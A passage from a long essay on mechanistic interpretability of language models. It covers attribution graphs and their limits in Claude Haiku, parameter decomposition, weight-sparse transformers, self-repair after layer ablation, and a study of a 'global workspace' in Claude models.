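The "6 + 9" feature also works outside arithmetic problems. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, at the point where the model had to predict the year, 1995. The year of each volume is 1959 plus the volume number, so the last digit of the year for volume 36 comes from adding 6 and 9. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for "9 + 9", the model predicted 1998. This is better evidence that the feature has its own function than any experiment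 on a single sum, because nobody chose the feature with journals in mind.

The operation's effect on the answer still depends on the context. In "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards writing "9", but they also feed later features that use the 9 to reach 27. One can describe the operation by itself, but explaining what its result will be used for requires describing the rest of the model.

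Even in simple arithmetic, the researchers mislabelled some features when they relied on examples of text. They thought one "6 + 9" feature represented sums ending in 5, because a 5 usually came next. They expected such mistakes to be worse for subjects like refusal, where nobody can list all the possible inputs.

### Coverage and accuracy

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They were judging a method they had developed, and they said it was hard to be precise. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

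Ameisen and colleagues also used two scores to measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than errors. The *replacement score* is the share of influence from the prompt to the answer that passes only through features, not error nodes. In one comparison on the same prompt, it was 0.61 for the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 for per-layer transcoders. The *completeness score*, which gives partial credit for nodes whose inputs are mostly explained, was 0.80 and 0.78, respectively. The cross-layer design thus helped mainly by providing paths without error nodes.

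Other designs have brought only small improvements so far. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compared four ways of limiting how many features can be active, using 100 prompts. When each method was allowed 360 active features per token, the paper's own method scored 0.04 higher than a per-layer limit on replacement and 0.008 higher on completeness.

These scores measure how much of the local replacement model's computation the features account for, but they don't show whether the original model works the same way. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. The influence that a graph assigned to one feature over another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature on the second. They also made the same changes to both models. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of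 about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

A graph is therefore most trustworthy for effects that span only a few layers. The explanations that interest researchers often span most of the network, so they have to be validated mainly by interventions on each prompt. Ameisen and colleagues call this validation very coarse, because they usually changed whole groups of features and chose the range of layers where the change had the largest effect.

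Sometimes the errors hide the whole mechanism being studied. Haiku refused a misspelt, erratically capitalised request for malware, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal features.

Graphs also omit inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can matter. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question. They are on by default, but features for well-known people suppress them, so a graph for a question about Michael Jordan leaves them out. The researchers found them by comparing this question with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin".

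### How attention patterns form

The most serious omission is why attention heads attend to particular positions. A graph includes the information that heads carry from one position to another, but it treats the attention patterns as frozen. Ameisen and colleagues found that this made their graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts.

Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" promotes the answer, but not that the model attends to this word because it follows "Aunt". Researchers had already explained that step in smaller models with induction heads, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that leaving it out might count as a step backwards.

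In another example, the model is asked what year the Second World War ended and correctly picks option B, 1945. According to the graph, it answers "B" because of a feature that is active on the text of option B. The graph doesn't show how the model recognized 1945 as the right year. In a separate search, the researchers found three features that fire on correct answers and confirmed with interventions that these features affect the model's answer, but they could only guess at how attention uses them.

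An attribution graph of the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small would have the same limitation. The circuit's S-Inhibition heads change where the Name Mover heads attend. Because attention is frozen, the graph could show a head copying "Mary" but not what made it attend less to "John". Attribution graphs thus describe features in more detail than Wang and colleagues could, but they omit the changes in attention on which that earlier explanation depended.

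Attention is hard to include because a head's attention from one position to another depends on the product of a query and a key. Researchers can divide this product among pairs of features, one from each position, but the number of pairs grows quickly. With 235 active features at each position, there could be about 55,000 pairs for one head and one pair of positions.

Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explained attention patterns through interactions between features and added this information to attribution graphs. So the omission is not permanent, but researchers have kept working on the problem. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) still said that the field lacked tools for understanding why a model attends to a particular token.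 Its method divides the joint space of queries and keys into a few interpretable components, and a head attends strongly where the query's and key's components line up.

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) took another approach in *HeadVis*, building an interactive tool for examining attention heads across large amounts of text. Whole heads have therefore remained useful parts, even for a group that had replaced neurons with features. This fits the retracing reading, according to which parts from earlier work should survive in later accounts.

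*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) changes the model instead of the method, training GPT-2 further to make its attention sparse. It then computes attribution graphs of the retrained model, which may not apply to the original.

### Later tests and uses

Other researchers have extended the method to different kinds of models. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used per-layer transcoders on Gemma 3 4B, which processes images as well as text, and relied on human experts to derive the final circuit from each graph. *DifFRACT* (2026) traced circuits in FLUX.1, an image generator. In the three blocks it compared, transcoders predicted the MLP outputs about as accurately as sparse autoencoders with the same number of active features, or slightly better, so learning to imitate a computation seems to reduce accuracy only slightly, if at all. Software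 such as *CLT-Forge* (2026), a library for training cross-layer transcoders and building the graphs, has made the method available outside Anthropic.

Researchers have also re-examined the well-known claim that Haiku plans its rhymes. Lindsey and colleagues reported that when Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, features for possible last words, such as "rabbit", are active at the line break before the second line. When they added features for a chosen word at this point in 25 poems, the second line ended with that word in 70% of cases. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set two conditions for claiming that a model plans: it must represent the word before writing it, and that representation must affect what it writes. Stating such conditions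 in advance makes the claim easier to disprove than when researchers begin with a graph and look for a story in it.

The most direct challenge concerns the choice of parts. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". Its replacement models keep only the most active of the original neurons and add small trained corrections to their combined output. Transcoders predicted the MLP outputs about as accurately as the simpler of these models. But putting transcoders into the network changed its predictions substantially more than putting in any of the neuron-based models did.

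Ameisen and colleagues had found the opposite, with transcoders clearly outperforming neurons. But they set weakly active neurons to zero without training any corrections, which put the neurons at a disadvantage. They also expected graphs of raw neurons to yield useful insights.

A neuron-based replacement model could still be harder to interpret, because a neuron can have several meanings even when the model preserves the network's predictions. But the result weakens the case for abandoning neurons. If many transcoder features are close to neurons, they are less new than they seemed, much as Gorton's dictionary for InceptionV1 kept the curve neurons.

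### Whether the graphs localize anything in Haiku

Attribution graphs are a form of complex localization over newly chosen parts. Each graph divides the work behind one answer among many features with different tasks, and later features build on the results of earlier ones. Routes run in parallel, and some features affect the answer both directly and through other features, as the "Texas" feature does. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel mechanisms on almost every prompt.

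However, the forward order is partly a result of the method. In a local replacement model with frozen attention, a feature can only add to or subtract from the inputs of later features. It can't change where a head attends, so it can't change which other features can influence one another. The method therefore excludes, by design, most of the dependence that would mark an integrated system. The fermentation chemists had a similar problem when they judged every intermediate by a test that suited a simple chain.

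The cross-layer transcoder can also hide dependence. On the Copenhagen prompt, the per-layer graph showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing one another over successive layers, but the cross-layer graph did not. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if this reinforcement also happens in the original model, here the small research model, the simpler cross-layer graph misrepresents it.

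It is also unclear what an attribution graph localizes, because its transcoder features belong to the replacement model and not to the original. A cross-layer feature can represent work that the original model does in many MLPs. On Ylikoski's account, a part may be scattered over several places, so such a feature could still correspond to a part of the original. But this requires evidence that the scattered activity acts as a unit in the original, and closely matching the original's outputs does not show that it does.

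Grouping the features creates another difficulty. The researchers put features for different subjects into the "Texas" group because those features play the same role on this prompt, but they might play different roles on a question about Texan law. "Texas" is thus a part known by its function, as zymase was, although the researchers could at least list the features in it.

A graph also applies to only one prompt, because the error nodes and frozen attention patterns change with the text. Lindsey and colleagues compared graphs for three prompts that asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups that the three languages shared, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. The general explanation was the same in each language, but the features that remained after pruning varied considerably. Ameisen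 and colleagues also looked for a feature that makes Haiku write "during", but found none that was active on all 12 prompts that the model completed with that word.

As Lindsey and colleagues say, a graph alone is a hypothesis about Haiku, and how far it becomes a localization depends on the experiments that follow. In the Dallas example, the experiments support the fairly modest claim that Haiku represents the state at an intermediate stage, and that the activity the "Texas" features stand for carries this information. They do not establish that the individual features are parts of Haiku, or that Haiku finds other capitals in the same way.

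The "6 + 9" feature has the same function in sums and in journal references, and researchers know exactly which sums activate it. Ameisen and colleagues also examined the weights between features, which don't depend on the prompt. When they included only the features active during addition, these weights formed a general version of the graph for 36 + 59. For most other subjects, interference made such weights hard to interpret. Even for addition, the weights belong to the transcoder, which learned to reproduce the outputs of Haiku's MLPs but wasn't required to compute them in the same way.

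## Parts found in the weights and networks trained to have separable parts

The features in an attribution graph belong to a substitute network, so researchers still have to show that the original network has matching parts. They can avoid this step by looking for parts in the original network's weights, which it computes with, or by training a new network whose parts are easier to separate.

### Writing the weights as a sum

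Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced a method called attribution-based parameter decomposition. It treats all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers and writes that list as a sum of components, each a list of the same length. There are endless ways to do this, just as 10 can be 7 + 3 or 12 − 2, so the method looks for components that meet three conditions:

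- *Faithfulness.* The components add up to the original weights.
- *Minimality.* The network needs only a few of them to produce its output on any one input.
- *Simplicity.* Each component involves as few layers as possible, and as few directions as possible within each layer. Otherwise the whole network could count as a single component.

A component can span neurons, attention heads and layers. Braun and colleagues give the example of a network in which neurons scattered over several layers store the fact that the sky is blue. They argue that a single component could still hold this fact, and that removing that component should change the output only on inputs where the network uses the fact.

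Training repeats two steps. The program first estimates how much each component affects the output, using gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the weights. It then runs the network with only a fixed number of the most influential components and adjusts them to bring the output closer to the original network's.

The researchers first tested this on Elhage and colleagues' toy model, with five features in two dimensions. Its weight matrix W has two rows and five columns, one column per feature, so

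W = Z₁ + Z₂ + Z₃ + Z₄ + Z₅,

where Z₁ is a copy of W with every column except the first set to zero, and so on. If only feature 2 is present, Z₂ alone gives the same hidden values as W, because the other columns multiply zeros. The other columns come into play when the network reads the features back, but there they mostly add interference, which the ReLU removes. The five Z's are therefore good candidates for the network's parts. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to split up a matrix, would find at most two parts because W has only two rows.

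The learned components pointed in almost the same directions as the columns of W, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but were about 11% too short. The researchers had to adjust the method for this small network, where interference is strong, but got similar results without the adjustment on a network with 40 features in ten dimensions. The method can recover more parts than there are dimensions, at least in a network simple enough for researchers to know the correct parts beforehand.

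### Removing components in every combination

Each of these components takes as much memory as the whole network, and researchers have to guess how many to keep active. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed both problems. They split each weight matrix separately:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + …

Each term, called a subcomponent, measures how strongly the incoming activations point in the direction V and writes a matching amount in the direction U. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which leaves room for superposition. A full component may consist of several subcomponents.

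Instead of fixing how many are active, the researchers train small networks to predict each subcomponent's *causal importance* g on each input, a number from 0 to 1. They then multiply the subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 stays intact, while one with g = 0 may end up anywhere between fully present and absent. Training penalizes both changes in the network's output and high values of g.

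The random strengths make this a stricter test than switching off all the unimportant subcomponents together. Suppose two subcomponents add 3 and −3 to the same output. Removing both changes nothing, so both would look unused. Removing only one changes the output by 3, which shows that the network uses them.

This also discourages the splitting that was a problem with sparse autoencoders. Suppose a decomposition had a separate component for every text in the training data and marked it as important only for that text. The output would be right with all the other components off, but if they were partly on, their effects would add to that of the important component and spoil the output.

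To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues inserted a matrix into the toy model that passes the two hidden values on unchanged. A transcoder with a large enough dictionary could divide this step among more and more specialized entries. Their method could use up to 20 subcomponents but needed only two, the fewest that can add up to this matrix. It also recovered the five columns of W almost exactly, with lengths less than 1% off. The earlier method failed on this network.

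### Two answers for one matrix

Both teams also studied the network with 50 neurons and 100 inputs. Bhagat and colleagues found that its training target had accidentally mixed the features. The mixing affects why the network performs well, but researchers can still study how its weights divide into parts.

Both methods split the weights leading into the neurons into 100 parts, one per input, but they gave different results for the weights leading out. Braun and colleagues had found about 100 parts there too. Bushnaq and colleagues found 50 subcomponents that were active together and concluded that the whole matrix was one part. They had been unsure what to expect, and they attributed the earlier result to a poor choice of how many components to keep active.

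Their own answer also depends on a setting, because the outgoing weights split into about 100 subcomponents again when the penalty on importance is stronger. Gorton had a similar problem with neuron 359 in InceptionV1. But here the stronger penalty also made the decomposed network worse at reproducing the original's output, which is a reason to prefer the undivided matrix. It is still worrying that two closely related methods, both designed to find a network's true parts, disagreed about a network with only 50 neurons.

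### A language model with 67 million parameters

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained and decomposed a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. It appears to be the largest complete language model decomposed in this way as of October 2026. Earlier work had covered only a single layer of GPT-2 small. Besides weakening supposedly unimportant subcomponents to random strengths, the new version of the method searches for the combination of them whose weakening does the most damage, and trains the decomposition to withstand it. According to the team's announcement, *Linkpost interpreting language model parameters*, this search seemed important for identifying which subcomponents an answer depends on.

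The researchers allowed 38,912 subcomponents for the model's 24 weight matrices, and about 10,000 remained in use. An average of 205 were important for each token. Keeping only the important ones preserved some of the model's ability but made it much weaker. Its prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training.

Changing the number of available subcomponents had little effect on how many the decomposition used. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated it with between half and four times the original number, and each time it used 6,500 to 7,000, by a somewhat different count. Transcoders trained on the same model used nearly every entry in their dictionaries, however large. This contrast is the strongest evidence that parts in the weights are less arbitrary than activation features. However, a language model rated the subcomponents about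 as coherent as ordinary transcoder features once the researchers ignored low importance values. The decomposition also gave a better trade-off between accuracy and sparsity, but not when every method used the same training objective.

Unlike transcoders, the method also works on attention, where it finds parts that do not match individual heads. The model's second layer has one head that attends mainly to the previous token. The method found a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent that together favour nearby tokens. Both have their largest weights in that head but also have substantial weights in others. Their interaction is strongest over short distances in those heads too. If this holds generally, some tasks that researchers attributed to single heads are performed by parts spread across several.

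In the same layer, one query subcomponent responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs, and one key subcomponent responds to "it". Together they detect "it" followed by such a verb. Each responds to identifiable words, but its function depends on the other. Graphs with frozen attention leave out this kind of dependence.

If the parts are real, changing one should have a predictable effect. The researchers rewrote a subcomponent involved in emoticons so that the model would follow a colon with "o". The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. Fine-tuning on only ten examples disturbed nearby text less than the edit did, but disturbed other text more. The researchers admitted that they had picked an easy case. In a hackathon project, *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, results improved when the author trained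 just the one subcomponent whose description mentioned only German. Both experiments suggest that the subcomponents correspond to something in the model, but neither shows that another division would have worked less well.

The decomposition did badly under a more thorough search for damaging combinations, which found sets of supposedly unimportant parts that drastically change the output. The damage was measured by the KL divergence between the two models' predictions, which is zero when the predictions are identical. It was 0.83 after a search of 20 steps, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320.

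This need not mean that the parts are wrong. Even in a nearly decomposable system, a determined search could find a combination in which weak interactions add up, so Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict. They don't know how much robustness is enough. They also assume that a typical network does not use all its mechanisms equally on every input, since otherwise it could not have separable parts. Their method relies on this assumption to look for the best division, so finding a division does not confirm the assumption. They have not explained how the subcomponents interact at the network's nonlinear steps, which they consider necessary for a full account of its computation.

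### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained new models to predict Python code, with only a few connections per neuron. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the share they kept from all the weights to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also allowed only about one in four activations to be nonzero.

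A neuron with few connections can't easily share many features with other neurons. To test whether this led to simpler circuits, the researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing some code. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping it accurate, fixing the removed parts at their average activations. They did this for a sparse model and for a dense model (one with ordinary connections) that predicted code about equally well overall. At the same accuracy on the tasks, the remaining circuits were roughly 16 times smaller in the sparse model. Removing only the circuit from the sparse model severely impaired its performance.

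The researchers measured a circuit's size by its number of connections, which favours the sparse model. If ten neurons read from ten channels, a dense layer has 100 connections, but a sparse one may have only ten. Some of the 16-fold difference therefore comes directly from the sparse design. The researchers' findings from the sparse model's circuits are better evidence that those circuits are simpler.

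One circuit closes a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes and nine connections, and works in two steps:

1. The first MLP produces two signals at the opening mark. One indicates that a quotation mark is present, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

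Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. From this, Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long inner list would dilute the average and make the model close only one bracket. The complete sparse model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. The researchers also caused the sparse model to make errors by placing unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list.

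These are the clearest explanations of circuits in a language model so far, but the researchers chose the three circuits they studied by hand partly because those circuits looked simple. Circuits for harder tasks still spread some concepts over several nodes that also have other functions.

A sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. Making a model of a given size sparser produces smaller circuits but worse predictions. A larger model can improve both, but the researchers had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They think better software and training could reduce the computation needed, but that sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

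### A proposal for localized hardware

Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, propose building the separation into the hardware. Citing *Discovering Complexity*, they argue that an AI system is more interpretable the more it supports localization. They call a model localized if it avoids interactions among many features unless these improve its predictions considerably. This definition is closer to near-decomposability than to assigning tasks to parts.

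Their main example is a generalized additive model, which predicts y by adding up separate functions of its inputs:

y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

One can study each function alone because no input changes the effect of another. Such models compete well with neural networks on some small datasets, but they need extra terms to capture effects that depend on combinations of inputs. Seet and colleagues argue that today's chips encourage dense networks because information moves quickly and easily between processors. With slower connections, they argue, designers would have to give each node more complicated work and let the nodes communicate less. They consider electronic, chemical and mechanical versions of such hardware and favour machines made of rigid moving molecules, though they judge these the furthest from being practical to make.

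Seet and colleagues argue by analogy and trained no network to test their argument. Their comparison with the brain points to a weakness. Signals between biological neurons are slow, but Seet and colleagues concede that the brain is hard to call interpretable because its neurons compute functions that do not fit familiar mathematics. Moving complexity from the connections into the nodes makes the nodes easier to separate but each one harder to explain. Seet and colleagues recognize this and propose also penalizing complicated interactions within nodes, but they have not shown that a model could remain capable under that penalty.

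### Finding parts and building them in

Parameter decomposition is another way to divide the same network into parts. Like the switch from neurons to activation features, it fits the restoration reading, but this time researchers had better evidence that the number of parts was not simply their own choice. The network existed before anyone tried to divide it, so a decomposition that fails is a wrong description of that network.

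Sparse training instead produces a network with weak or absent connections between most of its parts. In Simon's example of heat in a building, this is like insulating the walls so that each room can be studied alone for longer. Sparsely trained networks can close strings and count brackets with a few separable parts, but ordinary networks may not do these things in the same way.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary networks do not divide so neatly. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that many of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, but not those in dense models, which included Pythia-70m, an ordinary pretrained model. This suggests that single weights are not the parts of ordinary networks, though subcomponents made from many weights still could be. Sparse models also need more compute, which is a reason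 to doubt that ordinary training would arrive at the same design, although some of the extra compute is due to current hardware and training methods.

In the bracket experiment, by contrast, a mistake predicted from a sparse circuit also occurred in dense models, so those models may average over brackets too. But any mechanism that becomes less reliable over long lists could produce the same error, so researchers would have to look inside the dense models to find out which mechanism they use.

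Gao and colleagues made a first attempt at this with *bridges*, which translate between the activations of a dense model and those of a sparse model trained to match it. In the sparse model, they changed a signal for double quotation marks to look like one for single quotation marks, then translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar change to a signal for lines of code that end in a colon had a weaker effect.

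These results show that the dense model contains activity that affects the same choice, but not that it reaches the choice through the same steps. The bridges learn a sparse description of the dense model's activations, much as a sparse autoencoder does, so a circuit in the sparse model is still only a hypothesis about the dense one.

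## Self-repair, feedback and a shared workspace

Researchers use parameter decomposition and sparse training to find parts they can study one at a time. In ordinary language models, removing one part often changes how much the others contribute, as with the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout caused those heads. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a much larger model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

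### How later layers make up for a missing one

McGrath and colleagues gave 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", to a Chinchilla-family model with 32 layers and 7 billion parameters. They ablated one layer at a time at the last position, replacing the layer's output with its outputs on 15 other prompts in turn, and measured how the logit of the model's preferred next token changed.

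Because every layer adds its output to the residual stream, the logit is a sum:

logit = (c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …) / σ,

where each c is the contribution of one attention or MLP layer and σ is a factor by which the model rescales the stream. A layer's *direct effect* is its own term in this sum. Its *total effect* is the change in the logit when researchers ablate the layer and let all later layers respond. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since an ablation also deprives later layers of information they may need. For most prompts and layers it was smaller.

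To find out why, McGrath and colleagues compared every layer's direct effect before and after an ablation. When they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more than usual, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. The later MLPs, which normally lower the score of the token the model favours, lowered it less when attention had done less to raise it.

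In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. They were especially regular at layer 23, where the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variation in the response. Almost all of that response came from the MLPs. Attention layers contributed more when the ablated layer was earlier in the network. The most predictable compensation was therefore not one set of heads taking over from another.

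The word "repair" may also wrongly suggest that the model changes how it works in response to damage. Suppose a layer adds 1 to the logit and later MLPs always cancel 70% of whatever it adds. Removing the layer then lowers the logit by only 0.3, because the MLPs no longer subtract 0.7. The MLPs follow the same rule throughout, even though the result looks like 70% repair. On Ahmad and colleagues' account, most of the backup heads also follow a fixed rule.

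Rescaling can also look like repair. Suppose the ablated layer contributed 2 and the other layers together contributed 8. If σ stays at 1, the logit falls from 10 to 8. But if the ablation also shrinks σ to 0.9, the logit is 8/0.9 ≈ 8.9, so nearly half the loss appears to have been repaired even though no later layer responded. But rescaling can't be the main explanation of the examples McGrath and colleagues describe. A smaller σ would enlarge all the remaining contributions in the same proportion, including the negative ones, whereas they saw one attention layer's contribution grow and the negative MLP contributions shrink.

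It is unclear why a model would learn to compensate for damage that never occurs in ordinary use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself occasionally breaks a component, so that models with some redundancy do better. If compensation is only a by-product of rules like the one above, models need not have learned it to cope with damage.

Whatever the cause, a layer can matter a lot in the intact model yet appear unimportant when researchers remove it. McGrath and colleagues ask whether to credit the answer to the layer that normally produces it or to the layers that would produce it if that layer were removed. Their evidence is limited to whole layers and doesn't show whether layer 20 replaces the information layer 18 would have supplied or only layer 18's effect on the answer.

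In the same experiments, ablating an attention layer usually changed the direct effects of only a few later layers, which favours localization. McGrath and colleagues describe the layers as loosely coupled, which is roughly what Simon's condition of near-decomposability requires.

### Looking for a workspace

Compensation involves a few layers at a time, but in 2026 researchers at Anthropic reported a form of organization that connects much more of the network. They started from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 to explain how some information in the brain becomes available for speech and reasoning. In the theory, many specialized processors work in parallel, largely in isolation, and a shared workspace makes a small selection of their results available to all of them.

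Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated the main experiments on related models. They asked whether some of a model's representations function as a workspace while most of its processing happens without them. They took no position on whether the models have experiences.

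They began with information that a model could put into words. A small change to the residual stream at layer l and position t alters the final layer at that position and at every later one. For small changes the relationship is linear, so a table of numbers called a Jacobian can describe it. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these tables over positions and 1,000 prompts:

Jₗ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₗ,t, for all t′ ≥ t.

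Here hₗ,t is the stream at layer l and position t. Multiplying Jₗ by the matrix that converts the final stream into logits gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving the activations along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to write "spider" now or later. Averaging over prompts matters because a direction computed from a single prompt would also reflect whatever happens to lead to the word in that context.

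There are more tokens than dimensions, so these directions together can describe almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore defined the *J-space* as the activations that combine only a few of the directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. The J-space part of an activation never accounted for more than 10% of the variation.

They then tested five functional properties that researchers associate with conscious access in humans. The model should be able to report the contents of the J-space, change them when instructed, use them as intermediate steps in reasoning and apply different operations to the same content. Routine processing should be able to continue without those contents. Gurnee and colleagues chose the J-space's directions for their effect on words, so it passes the first test largely by construction, as they acknowledge, but it could have failed the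 other four.

### Swapping concepts

The experiments on reasoning resemble the Dallas experiment with attribution graphs. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", and the direction for "spider" is strongly active in its middle layers although the word never appears. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the activity along the "spider" and "ant" directions, the model answered "6". Across 50 two-step questions like this one, swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

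The "spider" direction might contain some of the answer "8", so the researchers compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then uses it to find the answer.

The researchers also tested whether the J-space has a special role or whether other directions for the same concept would work as well. They represented each concept in a second way, by averaging activations from prompts about it. They then split this average into a J-space part and a remainder, and swapped each part separately. In one experiment, the model had to choose an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. The other experiment used two-step questions.

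| What they swapped | Naming an item: new item among the five likeliest words | Two-step question: new answer likeliest |
|---|---|---|
| The J-space directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the averaged representation | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held at its normal values | 0% | 6% |

The remainder made up most of each representation but had much less effect, and nearly all of that effect passed through the J-space. The J-space should have some advantage, since the researchers selected its directions for their influence on the output. But on the two-step questions, swapping the directions for certain words changed the answers rather than those words, so the selection alone doesn't explain the result.

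The model also used the same representation for different operations. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China", the model answered questions about the capital, the language and the continent with the answers for China. Swaps worked less reliably across other subjects, with 76 of 192 succeeding, or 101 at double strength. Swaps of number words worked especially poorly. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or the directions found for number words don't match the ones it uses.

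The clearest evidence that some processing bypasses the J-space comes from comparing tasks that need the same information. Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. The model then said the language was French, and when asked for a well-known author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish.

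An experiment on line lengths gave a similar result. When the model continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right places, but no numbers appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked the model how long a line was, numbers did appear, and swapping them changed its answer from 46 to 65. The model evidently represents the count in both cases, but the count appears in the J-space only when the task requires it.

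Finally, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to write. Even the heaviest version of this ablation hardly affected performance on multiple-choice questions or sentiment judgments, while accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. The model also became much worse at summarizing, translating and writing sonnets.

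### Shared contents and missing processors

If the J-space is a workspace, many components should read from it. Gurnee and colleagues found that MLPs in the middle layers amplified J-space directions in their input about ten times as much as random directions. The MLPs did not amplify the directions that individual neurons write to any more than random ones. About 1% of attention heads in the relevant layers also copied J-space contents between positions much more faithfully than they copied other directions.

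The J-space is a set of directions that attention heads and MLPs write to and read from, so these findings don't make it the part of the model that reasons. Many reactions in fermentation similarly use or replenish ATP, but fermentation doesn't take place in the ATP. In both cases, the explanation depends on how the shared item connects the other parts.

Gurnee and colleagues say much less about those other parts. They give no evidence that processing outside the J-space consists of separate, specialized modules, which is half of the original theory. They also don't know what causes a representation to enter the J-space. Their method finds only concepts that a single token can name, and it lists them without showing how they relate. At some positions, the list makes no sense to readers.

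They also can't predict which tasks will need the J-space. They suggest that one could define automatic processing in a language model as whatever doesn't depend on the J-space, but then the claim that automatic processing bypasses the J-space is true by definition. The comparisons within one passage avoid this problem because they change only the task and keep the information the same. The problem is more likely to affect the results for the wider set of tasks.

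Outside commentators have examined the work, though at Anthropic's invitation. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, call it a landmark but list several differences from the brain. In their version of the theory, information enters the workspace by "ignition", a sudden change to an all-or-nothing state, which Gurnee and colleagues had not demonstrated in the first draft of their paper. They then gave the model blends of two country names. In the early layers, the activations followed the proportions of the blend, but from about 38% of the way through the network they settled close to one country or the other.

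Dehaene and Naccache also point out that the J-space has no units of its own. Its directions run through the same neurons that carry everything else, whereas their theory predicts that the brain has specialized cells with long connections. They don't think this affects whether a machine can have a workspace, but it matters for localization, because a researcher can't find this workspace by listing the architecture's components. Both commentators have an interest in the result because they helped develop the theory that the paper borrows, and Dehaene acknowledges using a Claude model for the first draft. According to the introduction to the *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, so those findings don't rest on Anthropic's models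 alone.

### Whether a forward pass can be an integrated system

A forward pass is one run through all the model's layers, producing the next token. Signals travel only from earlier layers to later ones, even between positions, because each layer's attention uses only what earlier layers have computed at previous positions. A late layer therefore can't influence an early one anywhere in the text until the model has written a new token.

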